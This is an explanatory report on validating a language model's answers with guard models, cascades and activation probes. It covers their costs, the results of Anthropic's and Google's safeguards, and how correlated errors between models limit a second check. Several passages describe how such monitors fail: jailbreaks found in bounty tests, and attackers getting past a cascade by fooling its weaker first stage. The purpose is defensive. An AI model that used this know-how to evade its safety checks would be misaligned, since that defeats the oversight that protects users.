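Earlier studies reported large improvements from self-correction. Huang and colleagues showed that some of these improvements depended on using the known right answers to decide when to stop. GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5% under that procedure, because it never revised a correct answer. When the known answers were not used, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The models could not reliably judge which of their answers needed changing.

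Other improvements came from giving the model better instructions at the review stage than it had received at the start. In one constrained writing task, self-correction had appeared to raise the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The shop should therefore put its rule about bleach in the generator's original instructions before it considers adding a critique step.

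These experiments used models from 2023, and developers have since trained models to correct themselves while reasoning. Tsui counted words that signal self-correction in several training sets. The median per example was zero in most of the conventional sets, but 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. Newer models may therefore revise more successfully. A company that wants revised answers can still limit the risk by first asking for a verdict on each answer in a new conversation, then having the generator rewrite only the answers that fail, and checking the new versions before customers see them.

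### Does the most capable model have to be the generator?

Some evidence suggests that a validator should be as capable as possible. Song and colleagues paired generators and validators of different sizes on mathematics problems. They found that larger validators improved a given generator's results more. A given validator helped less as the generator got larger, because a better generator's errors are harder to detect. Using a small model to check a large one sometimes produced no improvement.

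A smaller version of the generator may pass too many false statements when used as a validator. Davidson and colleagues found that the smaller models in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families lost more of their ability to reject false statements than to accept true ones. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, usually declined to answer questions about obscure facts, where it was almost always wrong, but it still judged other people's answers to them.

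The shop could get the same advantages with Welsh, Base64 and long policies by using an equally large model from another developer as the validator, and that model might have information that the generator lacks. A smaller model can also check well if it is fine-tuned. Anthropic's fine-tuned Haiku classifiers outperformed a larger model that had only been prompted.

A second large model costs more to run than a small guard model, and may cost more than asking the generator again. The shop would need either an account with another supplier, which would mean sending customers' conversations to a second company, or enough hardware to host both models. It would also have to retest the check whenever either supplier changed its model. For a small shop whose generator already checks its own recent answers well in a new conversation, these drawbacks may outweigh the improvement.

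## What checking costs, and how cascades and activation probes reduce it

A validator costs money for every exchange it reads, and an operator that runs its own also pays for the hardware. Validators also delay some answers and block some harmless requests. The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while Anthropic puts the figure for the system it described in January 2026 at roughly 1%. Much of that saving comes from two techniques. A cascade runs a cheap check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. An activation probe makes the first check cost almost nothing, because it reuses numbers the generator has already computed.

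### The bill for a million exchanges

Suppliers usually charge for language models by the token, with one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher price for those it writes. If a validator reads *R* tokens and writes *W*, then

cost of one check = *R* × (price per token read) + *W* × (price per token written).

Suppose the cleaning shop's validator reads a 600-token policy, a 100-token question and a 300-token answer, then writes a ten-token verdict. Over a million exchanges, it reads a billion tokens and writes ten million. The prices here are invented round numbers. A large model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, and a small guard model costs a tenth of that. The generator, which is the large model, reads 1,000 tokens per exchange, including the shop's instructions and product details, and writes the 300-token answer.

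| Task | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator writes the answers | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
| Small guard model gives a verdict | $200 | $10 | $210 |
| Small guard model reasons for 400 tokens first | $200 | $410 | $610 |
| Large model gives a verdict | $2,000 | $100 | $2,100 |
| Large model reasons for 400 tokens first | $2,000 | $4,100 | $6,100 |

When a validator gives only a verdict, nearly all of its cost comes from reading the input, so the shop would save more by shortening its policy than by shortening the verdict. The fourth row also gives the cost of having the generator check itself in a new conversation. At these prices, this self-check adds 42% to the bill, while the small guard model adds about 4%. A large model that reasons before each verdict costs more than generating the answers it checks.

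OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model of this last kind, with weights that anyone can download. It reasons about a policy in its input before it gives a verdict. According to OpenAI's technical report on the model, as summarised in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026), this reasoning takes a lot of time and computation. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to decide what its internal counterpart, Safety Reasoner, should assess. It sometimes also runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that the user doesn't have to wait, but the verdict may then arrive after the user has read the answer.

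### Delay, hardware and lost customers

Manohararajah and Thangarasa also measured how long a model takes to write a verdict. On an NVIDIA B300, a current data-centre processor, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote about 523 tokens per second for one user, so a 14-token verdict took 26.8 milliseconds. A 4-billion-parameter model took 39.0 milliseconds. Checking one long answer four times with the smaller model would add 107 milliseconds. At the same speed, 400 tokens of reasoning would take about three quarters of a second, and a guard model with a single-token verdict would need only about 2 milliseconds after reading the text. The researchers are promoting their own chip and ran the B300 with its serving software as shipped. They estimate that careful tuning would roughly halve their chip's advantage.

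A check on the prompt can run while the generator is working, so the customer is less likely to notice a delay. A check on the answer is more noticeable because, as Artificial Analysis points out, the operator may have to hold back text until the validator has approved it. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software, for example, checks answers in pieces of 200 tokens by default. Larger pieces require fewer checks, but the customer waits longer for the first words.

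Hosting a validator costs money even when nobody is using it. At another invented price, $3 an hour, a rented processor costs about $2,200 a month however many answers it checks. A busy machine also uses less electricity per check. With long conversations, the B300 used 994 millijoules per token for one user and 347 when sixteen shared it, though each of the sixteen waited three times as long between tokens. A small company would probably do better to pay a supplier by the token.

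Blocking harmless requests can cost more than all of this. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the validator blocks 1,000 of every million harmless exchanges. If one in ten of those customers would otherwise have made a purchase worth $20 in profit, the shop loses $2,000, nearly ten times what it pays for the small guard model. A cheaper validator can therefore cost the shop more overall if it blocks many more customers.

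### How a cascade saves money

In a cascade, every exchange goes through a first stage, which costs *c*₁ per exchange. The first stage passes a share *f* of the traffic, the escalation rate, to a second stage that costs *c*₂. The average cost per exchange is therefore

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂.

If the shop screens everything with the small guard model and sends the most suspicious 10% to the large one, checking a million exchanges costs $210 + 0.1 × $2,100 = $420, compared with $2,100 for sending everything to the large model. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of checking an exchange with the small and large models, and *f* is the fraction sent to the large one, the cascade is cheaper as long as *c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂ < *c*₂. This means *f* must be below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is 90% for the shop.

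The two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a real example. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5, and used an internal model about a third of its size and cost as the first stage. Both were exchange classifiers. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With *c*₂ set to 1, the formula gives

*C* = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433,

and the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total. That is the share the researchers report.

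Even if the first stage escalated nothing, the system would still use a third as much compute as running the second stage on everything. To reduce this much further, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute, because escalating less could not have saved much.

A cascade still works when its first stage raises many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. Anthropic's first stage flagged 10% of traffic, and blocking all of it would have made the product unusable. Because a second stage cleared the harmless exchanges, the researchers could set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

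In the simplest cascade, the second stage cannot correct the first stage's misses, because it never receives the exchanges that the first stage passed. If the first stage escalates 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 90% of those, the system blocks about 88%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, warn that an attacker can bypass the stronger model by fooling the weaker one. On a fixed set of test prompts, their cascades sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the first stage removed more false positives than true positives. They caution that this may not hold against attackers who are trying to get past the first stage.

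Attackers found weaknesses in Anthropic's cascade at about the same rate as in the single exchange classifier it replaced. In 569,000 queries, they found five attacks that worked on more than five of the eight forbidden questions, but none that worked on all eight. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In OpenAI's cascade for biology questions to GPT-5, a fast classifier first decides only whether the text is about biology, and a reasoning model then judges the text that is. To get past the first stage, an attacker would have to disguise the subject and not just the intent, which may be harder. The cost depends on the product, because the reasoning model has to check nearly all the traffic that is about biology. That share may be small on a general chat service, but a company selling software to biologists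 would send most of its traffic to the expensive second stage.

### How an activation probe works

As a generator processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. The generator uses these activations to predict the next token and normally discards them afterwards. An activation probe takes them as its input.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It has one weight for each number in the list, which developers set by training on labelled examples. For each token, the probe multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

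*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*.

Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If the activations are 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the constant is −1.5, then *z* = 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.2. A function called the sigmoid turns this into a probability:

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

Here the probability of harm is about 0.45. A *z* of 4 would give 0.98, and a *z* of −3 would give 0.05.

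Scores for single tokens are erratic, and one high score could stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average *z* over 16 consecutive tokens during training. If fifteen tokens have a score of −3 and one has a score of 4, the average is about −2.6, and the probability stays near 0.07. In use, they replace this average with a running one,

*e*ₜ = α*z*ₜ + (1 − α)*e*ₜ₋₁,

where α sets how much the newest token counts. The software then has to store only one number between tokens.

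Training the probe is also difficult, because the labels describe whole exchanges while the probe has to give a score after every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about drains, and only one becomes dangerous. An ordinary training method would penalise the probe for calling the opening harmless in the dangerous conversation and for calling it harmful in the other, which pushes its estimate towards 0.5. Anthropic's researchers instead weight each position's penalty in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ), where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score, so a position with a score of 4 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for calling the opening harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation. In their tests, this method worked better than the running maximum that Anthropic had used to train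 its earlier output classifier.

The arithmetic is tiny by the standards of language models. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, which Cunningham and colleagues take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, a probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token.

A separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion in total, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. It also has to process the conversation from the beginning, while the probe reuses activations the generator has already computed.

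### How good are probes on their own?

Probes perform better than their size suggests. In their 2025 work on re-using representations, Cunningham and colleagues compared how well probes and separate classifiers recognised prompts that sought help with biological weapons. The separate classifiers used 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the guarded model. A probe with a running average did better than the 2% classifier and worse than the 9% one. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier.

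The same paper also tested a method between a probe and a separate model, which retrains only the generator's last layer as a classifier and reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. This performed about as well as the classifier with a 25% compute overhead. The paper puts the method's own overhead at 4.25%, but calls that figure illustrative because the real one depends on confidential details of the model. The tests used attacks that people had written against other systems, so they don't show how well the probes would hold up against direct attacks.

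*Constitutional Classifiers++* tests a newer probe that uses activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whole exchanges. The test set was about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was kept out of the training data. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small model previously used as the cascade's first stage and almost matched the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which would matter to a shop whose customers ask about acids and bleach.

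### A probe and a classifier together

Adding a probe to a separate classifier can also help catch more attacks. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attack exchanges by each validator's score and compared the rankings. All three validators had learned from similar data, but the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller separate classifier's did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Adding the smaller classifier to Haiku helped much less.

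This result complicates the usual argument for a separate model. The probe depends entirely on the generator's activations, yet it complemented a separate classifier better than a second separate classifier did. However, agreement between rankings is only an indirect measure of how often two validators miss the same attack. The researchers also chose the weight for each pair of validators on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the combinations' results. Still, weighting the probe and Haiku equally worked nearly as well as the best weighting.

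Anthropic's final system uses the probe twice. The probe scores every exchange as the generator writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system bases its decision on

*z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).

The researchers compared this system with the three before it. In the table, "serious attacks" are those that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

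| System | Compute (previous safeguard = 100) | Serious attacks found per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column shows each safeguard's compute relative to Anthropic's version of the previous safeguard, not to generating answers. Reading 3.5 as 3.5% of the generator's compute would therefore overstate it. Relative to generation, Anthropic's estimate is about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

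The cascade formula accounts for most of the drop from 27.8 to 3.5. In the two-stage system, *C* was 0.433 times *c*₂, so a total of 27.8 implies a *c*₂ of about 64. The probe adds almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the new total should be 0.055 × 64, which is 3.5. Most of the reduction came from replacing the first stage, as expected from that stage's 77% share of the total. The cascade design explains only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8, because newer models and more efficient software also contributed.

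The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious attack in 198,000 queries. The attack took 30 hours to develop and failed on at least one of the eight questions. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the same number of queries would have produced 1.7 serious attacks, so finding one is no evidence that the two systems differ in security. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half the questions and raised the rewards before testing the last two systems. The results suggest that Anthropic cut the cost by a factor of eight without making the safeguard noticeably easier to break.

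The final system refused slightly more queries than the two-stage cascade. In December 2025, it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything, and would have refused 0.050% of queries. The cascade had refused 0.036%, or about 140 fewer per million. The 87% drop reported in Anthropic's announcement is relative to the original Constitutional Classifiers, which refused 0.38%. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

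### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Google DeepMind developed probes for Gemini at about the same time, to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that classify only prompts and read one layer in the middle of the model. This work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini products.

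The main difficulty was the length of prompts. People can give Gemini up to about a million tokens, such as the code of several large programs, and a harmful request may take up only one sentence. Averaging the token scores over the whole prompt hides that request. If 50 tokens have a score of 5 and 900,000 have a score of −1, the average is still −0.9997. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but it gives a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens 900,000 chances to produce a score above the threshold.

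Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones. In the table below, an attention probe learns which tokens should count most in the average.

| Validator | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
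| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers chose the probe in the fourth row for further work. It takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage can stand out but a single odd token usually can't. Training on long prompts worked at least as well, but the activations for those prompts did not fit in the processors' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

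The cascade built by Kramár and colleagues uses two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and otherwise sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same model whose activations the probe reads. The whole system therefore runs on one set of weights, and in the second stage the generator checks the prompt in a new context. They report that the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy.

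The reported escalation rates do not quite explain the saving. Flash judged 8% of prompts according to the main comparison, and about 3% according to an appendix. With a nearly free probe, the formula gives a cost of about a twelfth or a thirty-third of Flash's, not a fiftieth. This may be because the escalated prompts were shorter than average. A language model's cost depends on how many tokens it reads, so when lengths vary this much, *f* should be the share of tokens that the first stage escalates, not the share of prompts.

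The probe was also weaker than Flash against some kinds of attack. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where Flash missed 14%, and 42% of those from an automated red-teaming test, where Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic is more optimistic in its announcement, saying that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Its bounty results are consistent with that, but they come from a probe backed by a fine-tuned classifier, so they are weak evidence of how well the probe would do alone.

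### What probes require of the operator

A probe works with only one generator, because its weights refer to particular positions in that model's activations, and the same positions mean something else in another model. Even a new version of that generator needs a new probe and new thresholds, while a separate guard model can stay the same. A design like Anthropic's also needs a new check on how much the probe's score should count.

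Retraining a probe need not take much data or effort. Anthropic's researchers used about a quarter of their training examples for the probe and found that more did not help, and Google's training set had only 3,175 prompts. Most of the effort goes into collecting good examples and testing the result. An operator can reuse the examples, but must run them all through the new generator to get fresh activations.

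The operator also needs access to those activations. Manohararajah and Thangarasa point out that a company doesn't have this access when it uses another provider's model through an online service. If the cleaning shop rents its generator this way, the supplier may run probes for harms it cares about, such as weapons and cyberattacks, but the shop can't add one for bleach and descaler. The shop could train its own probe if it ran an open model on its own hardware, but for a small shop that would probably cost far more than the $210 per million exchanges it hoped to save.

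## Whether different models fail on different inputs

Whatever kind of validator the cleaning shop pays for, it helps only if it catches the harmful answers that the shop's own generator writes. A guard model's published miss rate doesn't settle that, because its developers measured it on harmful texts from many sources. The shop needs the conditional miss rate, which is the validator's miss rate on the inputs where the generator has already failed:

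conditional miss rate = P(validator passes the answer | this generator wrote it and it is harmful).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a generator writes 10,000 harmful answers and its validator has a published miss rate of 5%. If the validator misses this generator's answers at that rate, 500 of them reach users. If it misses 30% of them, 3,000 reach users, and the published rate can still be correct.

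The two rates differ when the same inputs mislead both models. A customer might ask what to use with a cleaner sold as "pure lemon power". A generator that doesn't connect the name with citric acid may suggest adding bleach, and a validator that also misses the connection will pass the suggestion. Two models have correlated errors if they err on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

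### Programs that fail together

Software engineers studied this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about its revival now that language models write programs cheaply. It was appealing because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, they fail together on one input in a million.

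Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind that multiplication. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million tests and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests.

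Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. Given the programs' individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than average. One of the Californian programs failed on 97 tests. A Virginian program failed on only 0.23% of all tests, but on 94 of those 97 (97%). Most pairs, though, shared few failures or none. Another Californian program failed on 260 tests, and no Virginian program failed on any of them.

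Shared mistakes in reasoning explain at least some of the joint failures. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one student missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave similar answers.

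### Why separate work does not make failures independent

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how this can happen without any contact between the teams. Their argument carries over to validators. Let θ(*x*) be the difficulty of a harmful text *x*, meaning the share of all the validators one might build that would miss it. Now pick two validators at random. On one particular text their errors are independent, so the chance that both miss it is θ(*x*)². The chance that both miss a text picked at random is the average of this over all texts:

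P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E is the average over texts, and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between texts. Simple multiplication gives only the E[θ]² term. The variance is never negative, so multiplication can only underestimate the joint miss rate.

Suppose 90% of harmful answers are easy to recognise, and a validator misses each with probability 0.01. The other 10% are hard, and it misses each with probability 0.91. Then

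E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10,

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083.

Each validator misses 10% of harmful answers. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1% of harmful answers, but they both miss 8.3%. The second validator misses 83% of the answers that the first missed, because those answers are more likely to be hard. Only 10% of all harmful answers are hard, compared with 91% of those that the first validator missed.

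Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if every input that can come up is equally difficult. Harmful text surely varies in difficulty. A plain recipe for a toxic gas is easier to recognise than one harmful sentence in a page of good cleaning advice.

The formula assumes that both validators come from the same population, so that what is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let the two programs come from deliberately different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure rate becomes

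P(both miss) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance at the end is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if each tends to do well on inputs where the other fails. This version also suits a generator and its validator better, because they do different jobs. θ_A is the chance that the generator writes something harmful in reply to a request, and θ_B is the chance that the validator then misses it.

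In the table, the invented miss rates stay at 0.01 and 0.91, and 10% of answers are hard for each validator. Only the overlap between the validators' sets of hard answers changes.

| Share of A's hard answers that are also hard for B | Both miss | B misses an answer that A missed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 83% |
| Half | 4.2% | 42% |
| One in ten | 1.0% | 10% |
| None | 0.2% | 2% |

The third row shows the result if the two models failed independently. If they never failed on the same input, the pair would do better than that. Littlewood and Miller showed that doing better than independence is possible in theory.

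In practice, different models can't be counted on to fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance between the two universities' programs in Knight and Leveson's data was positive. The one negative value they mention came from an experiment they consider contrived, in which errors were planted deliberately. They conclude that engineers have to measure how dependent two programs' failures are.

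They also point out that a very different method can be a bad choice if it is less reliable. In the example above, a second validator that erred independently of the first but missed 90% of harmful answers would leave 9% uncaught, which is worse than the 8.3% left by two similar validators. Replacing the second validator with a coin toss would leave only 5% uncaught, but it would block half of the harmless answers.

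Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second program but do not necessarily remove it. Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes and took the majority output. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Language models and their wrong answers

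Researchers can compare far more language models than student programs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They ignored questions that both got right, because two accurate models agree on those however different their errors are.

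| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed | 13% | 33% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both share a base architecture | 7.6 points | not measured |

The rates for guessing are correct only if all the wrong options are equally tempting, and they rarely are. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share, much as hard inputs made the students' programs fail together.

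On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered more to their agreement than whether they came from the same company. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A team that replaces a mediocre validator with a better one from another company should get fewer misses overall, but the remaining ones may be more like the generator's errors.

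Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 each got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which can also read images, agreed on 97% of their shared errors, but they are publicly known to be related.

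In the same paper, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the key for marking the other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was larger for models from the judge's own company, which fits other researchers' finding that judges favor models from their own family. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

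A validator's conditional miss rate here depends on how often it is wrong about the questions the generator fails, and how often it then prefers the same wrong answer. The leaderboard figures give only the second number, which Kim and colleagues measured at 60%. If we assume the validator gets half of the generator's failed questions wrong, it approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the generator's wrong answers. Each pair of models would need its own figure in place of the assumed half.

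In another test, closer to a validator's job, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a person's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the predicted correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of that correlation could come from the human ratings, because if a person rates a résumé too harshly, every model's rating of it will seem too high.

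Kim and colleagues also describe a similarity measure that Goel and colleagues published in 2025. It adjusts for accuracy and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, as Kim and colleagues' own measure does. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish two models that are both nearly certain of the same wrong answer from two that only just prefer it. The first pair is more worrying in a safety check because moving a threshold slightly won't help. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

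### Judges of a different design

The models on those leaderboards all work in much the same way, so a validator with a different design might do better. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared these with three ordinary language models that reason before they answer (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). All five models graded 5,003 items that people had already graded. Each item was a text and one criterion, and the texts included learners' essays, chemistry answers and a chatbot's replies to health questions.

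Seven of the nine collections used graded scales rather than yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven and checked the language models' grades for the same items. Of the 252 language-model grades, 242 (96.0%) were the same wrong grade as Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

Models that all tend to grade low would often agree on a wrong grade for that reason alone. To allow for this, the researchers counted how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other texts with the same human grade on the same criterion. These rates predicted 50.3% agreement with Jev's errors and 47.9% with the Decider's. The rest of the agreement depends on the particular texts. More expensive models from the same three suppliers did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

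These results limit how much accuracy a cascade can add. A cascade that starts with Jev keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the other items to a language model. It can gain accuracy over that language model alone only from the kept items that Jev gets right and the language model would get wrong. On the graded scales, there were at most 14 of these per collection. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the human grades to pick the best threshold, no cascade from Jev to one of the three cheaper models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. On most collections, though, such cascades could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

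The 96% should be read with caution because some of the "errors" may be defensible grades. In collections with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The result was milder for the Decider on the health replies, where each criterion needs only a yes or a no. The language models repeated 44.4% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%, so they would have corrected more than half.

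### Measuring it for safety verdicts

Kim and colleagues measured answers to questions, and Rao and Callison-Burch measured grades. An operator can't learn from either study how often a guard model passes harmful text from a particular generator. Agreement on wrong answers is also not a useful measure for safety verdicts. A verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so two validators that are both wrong about a text always agree, and the relevant measure is how often both are wrong.

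The experiments on safety checks described earlier only hint that different models fail on different inputs. The models that Phute and colleagues tested missed slightly more of their own harmful responses than of each other's. In Anthropic's experiment, a fine-tuned classifier's ranking of attacks resembled a probe's ranking less than it resembled a second classifier's. Neither result gives a reliable conditional miss rate.

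Anyone who has both validators can measure directly how much their errors overlap. Suppose people have confirmed that 1,000 of a generator's answers are harmful, and that validator A misses 50 of them and validator B misses 60. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 3 of the same answers. If both miss 30 of the same answers instead, B misses 60% of the harmful answers that A lets through, compared with 6% of harmful answers overall. Adding B then reduces the number that reach users from 50 to 30, rather than to 3.

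Comparing a validator with a generator is harder, because the generator's failures are not a random sample of harmful text. A validator may miss more of them because it shares the generator's gaps in knowledge, or just because they are mild. In Microsoft's data, nearly all the harmful answers to harmless prompts were mild. A fair test would run the validator on harmful answers from this generator and from others to the same prompts, matched for severity. If it misses both equally often, a validator from another family will probably not help, and the operator needs one that is better at recognising mild harm.

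Such a test also needs enough examples. If the shop finds 100 harmful answers and the validator misses five, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. That sample is large enough to rule out a miss rate of 30%, but not to tell 5% from 8%.

### Why models share failures

Different models probably share some errors because they learn from much of the same text. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. About four in five of these errors credited a script with a feature it lacks, and nearly half concerned whether people use the script for religion. The models' error patterns across the ten kinds of question were very similar, with rank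 correlations between 0.85 and 0.98.

Fukui attributes the bias to the text that all the models learn from. This is plausible, since the models come from competing companies and differ in design, but the experiment didn't vary the training text, so it can't rule out other explanations. For example, some of the questions may be hard to answer from the name of a script.

The same work gives an example of a weakness that models share. About 40 million people in West Africa use Adlam, a script for the Fulani language. Fukui reports that every major language model breaks its letters into raw bytes, so a passage takes roughly twenty times as many tokens as the same content in English. If a customer wrote to the shop in Adlam, a generator and a validator from different companies could both struggle to read the message. This is an inference from how the models divide up text. Fukui's questions were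 in English and tested what models know about scripts, not whether they recognise danger in text written in them.

Of the possible causes of shared errors, a shared base model has the most direct evidence. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same base architecture, even after controlling for other features. Guard models often share a base model with a generator because their developers, like HaloGuard's, start from an open model. Perplexity also fine-tuned the Decider from an open model, Qwen3.8.

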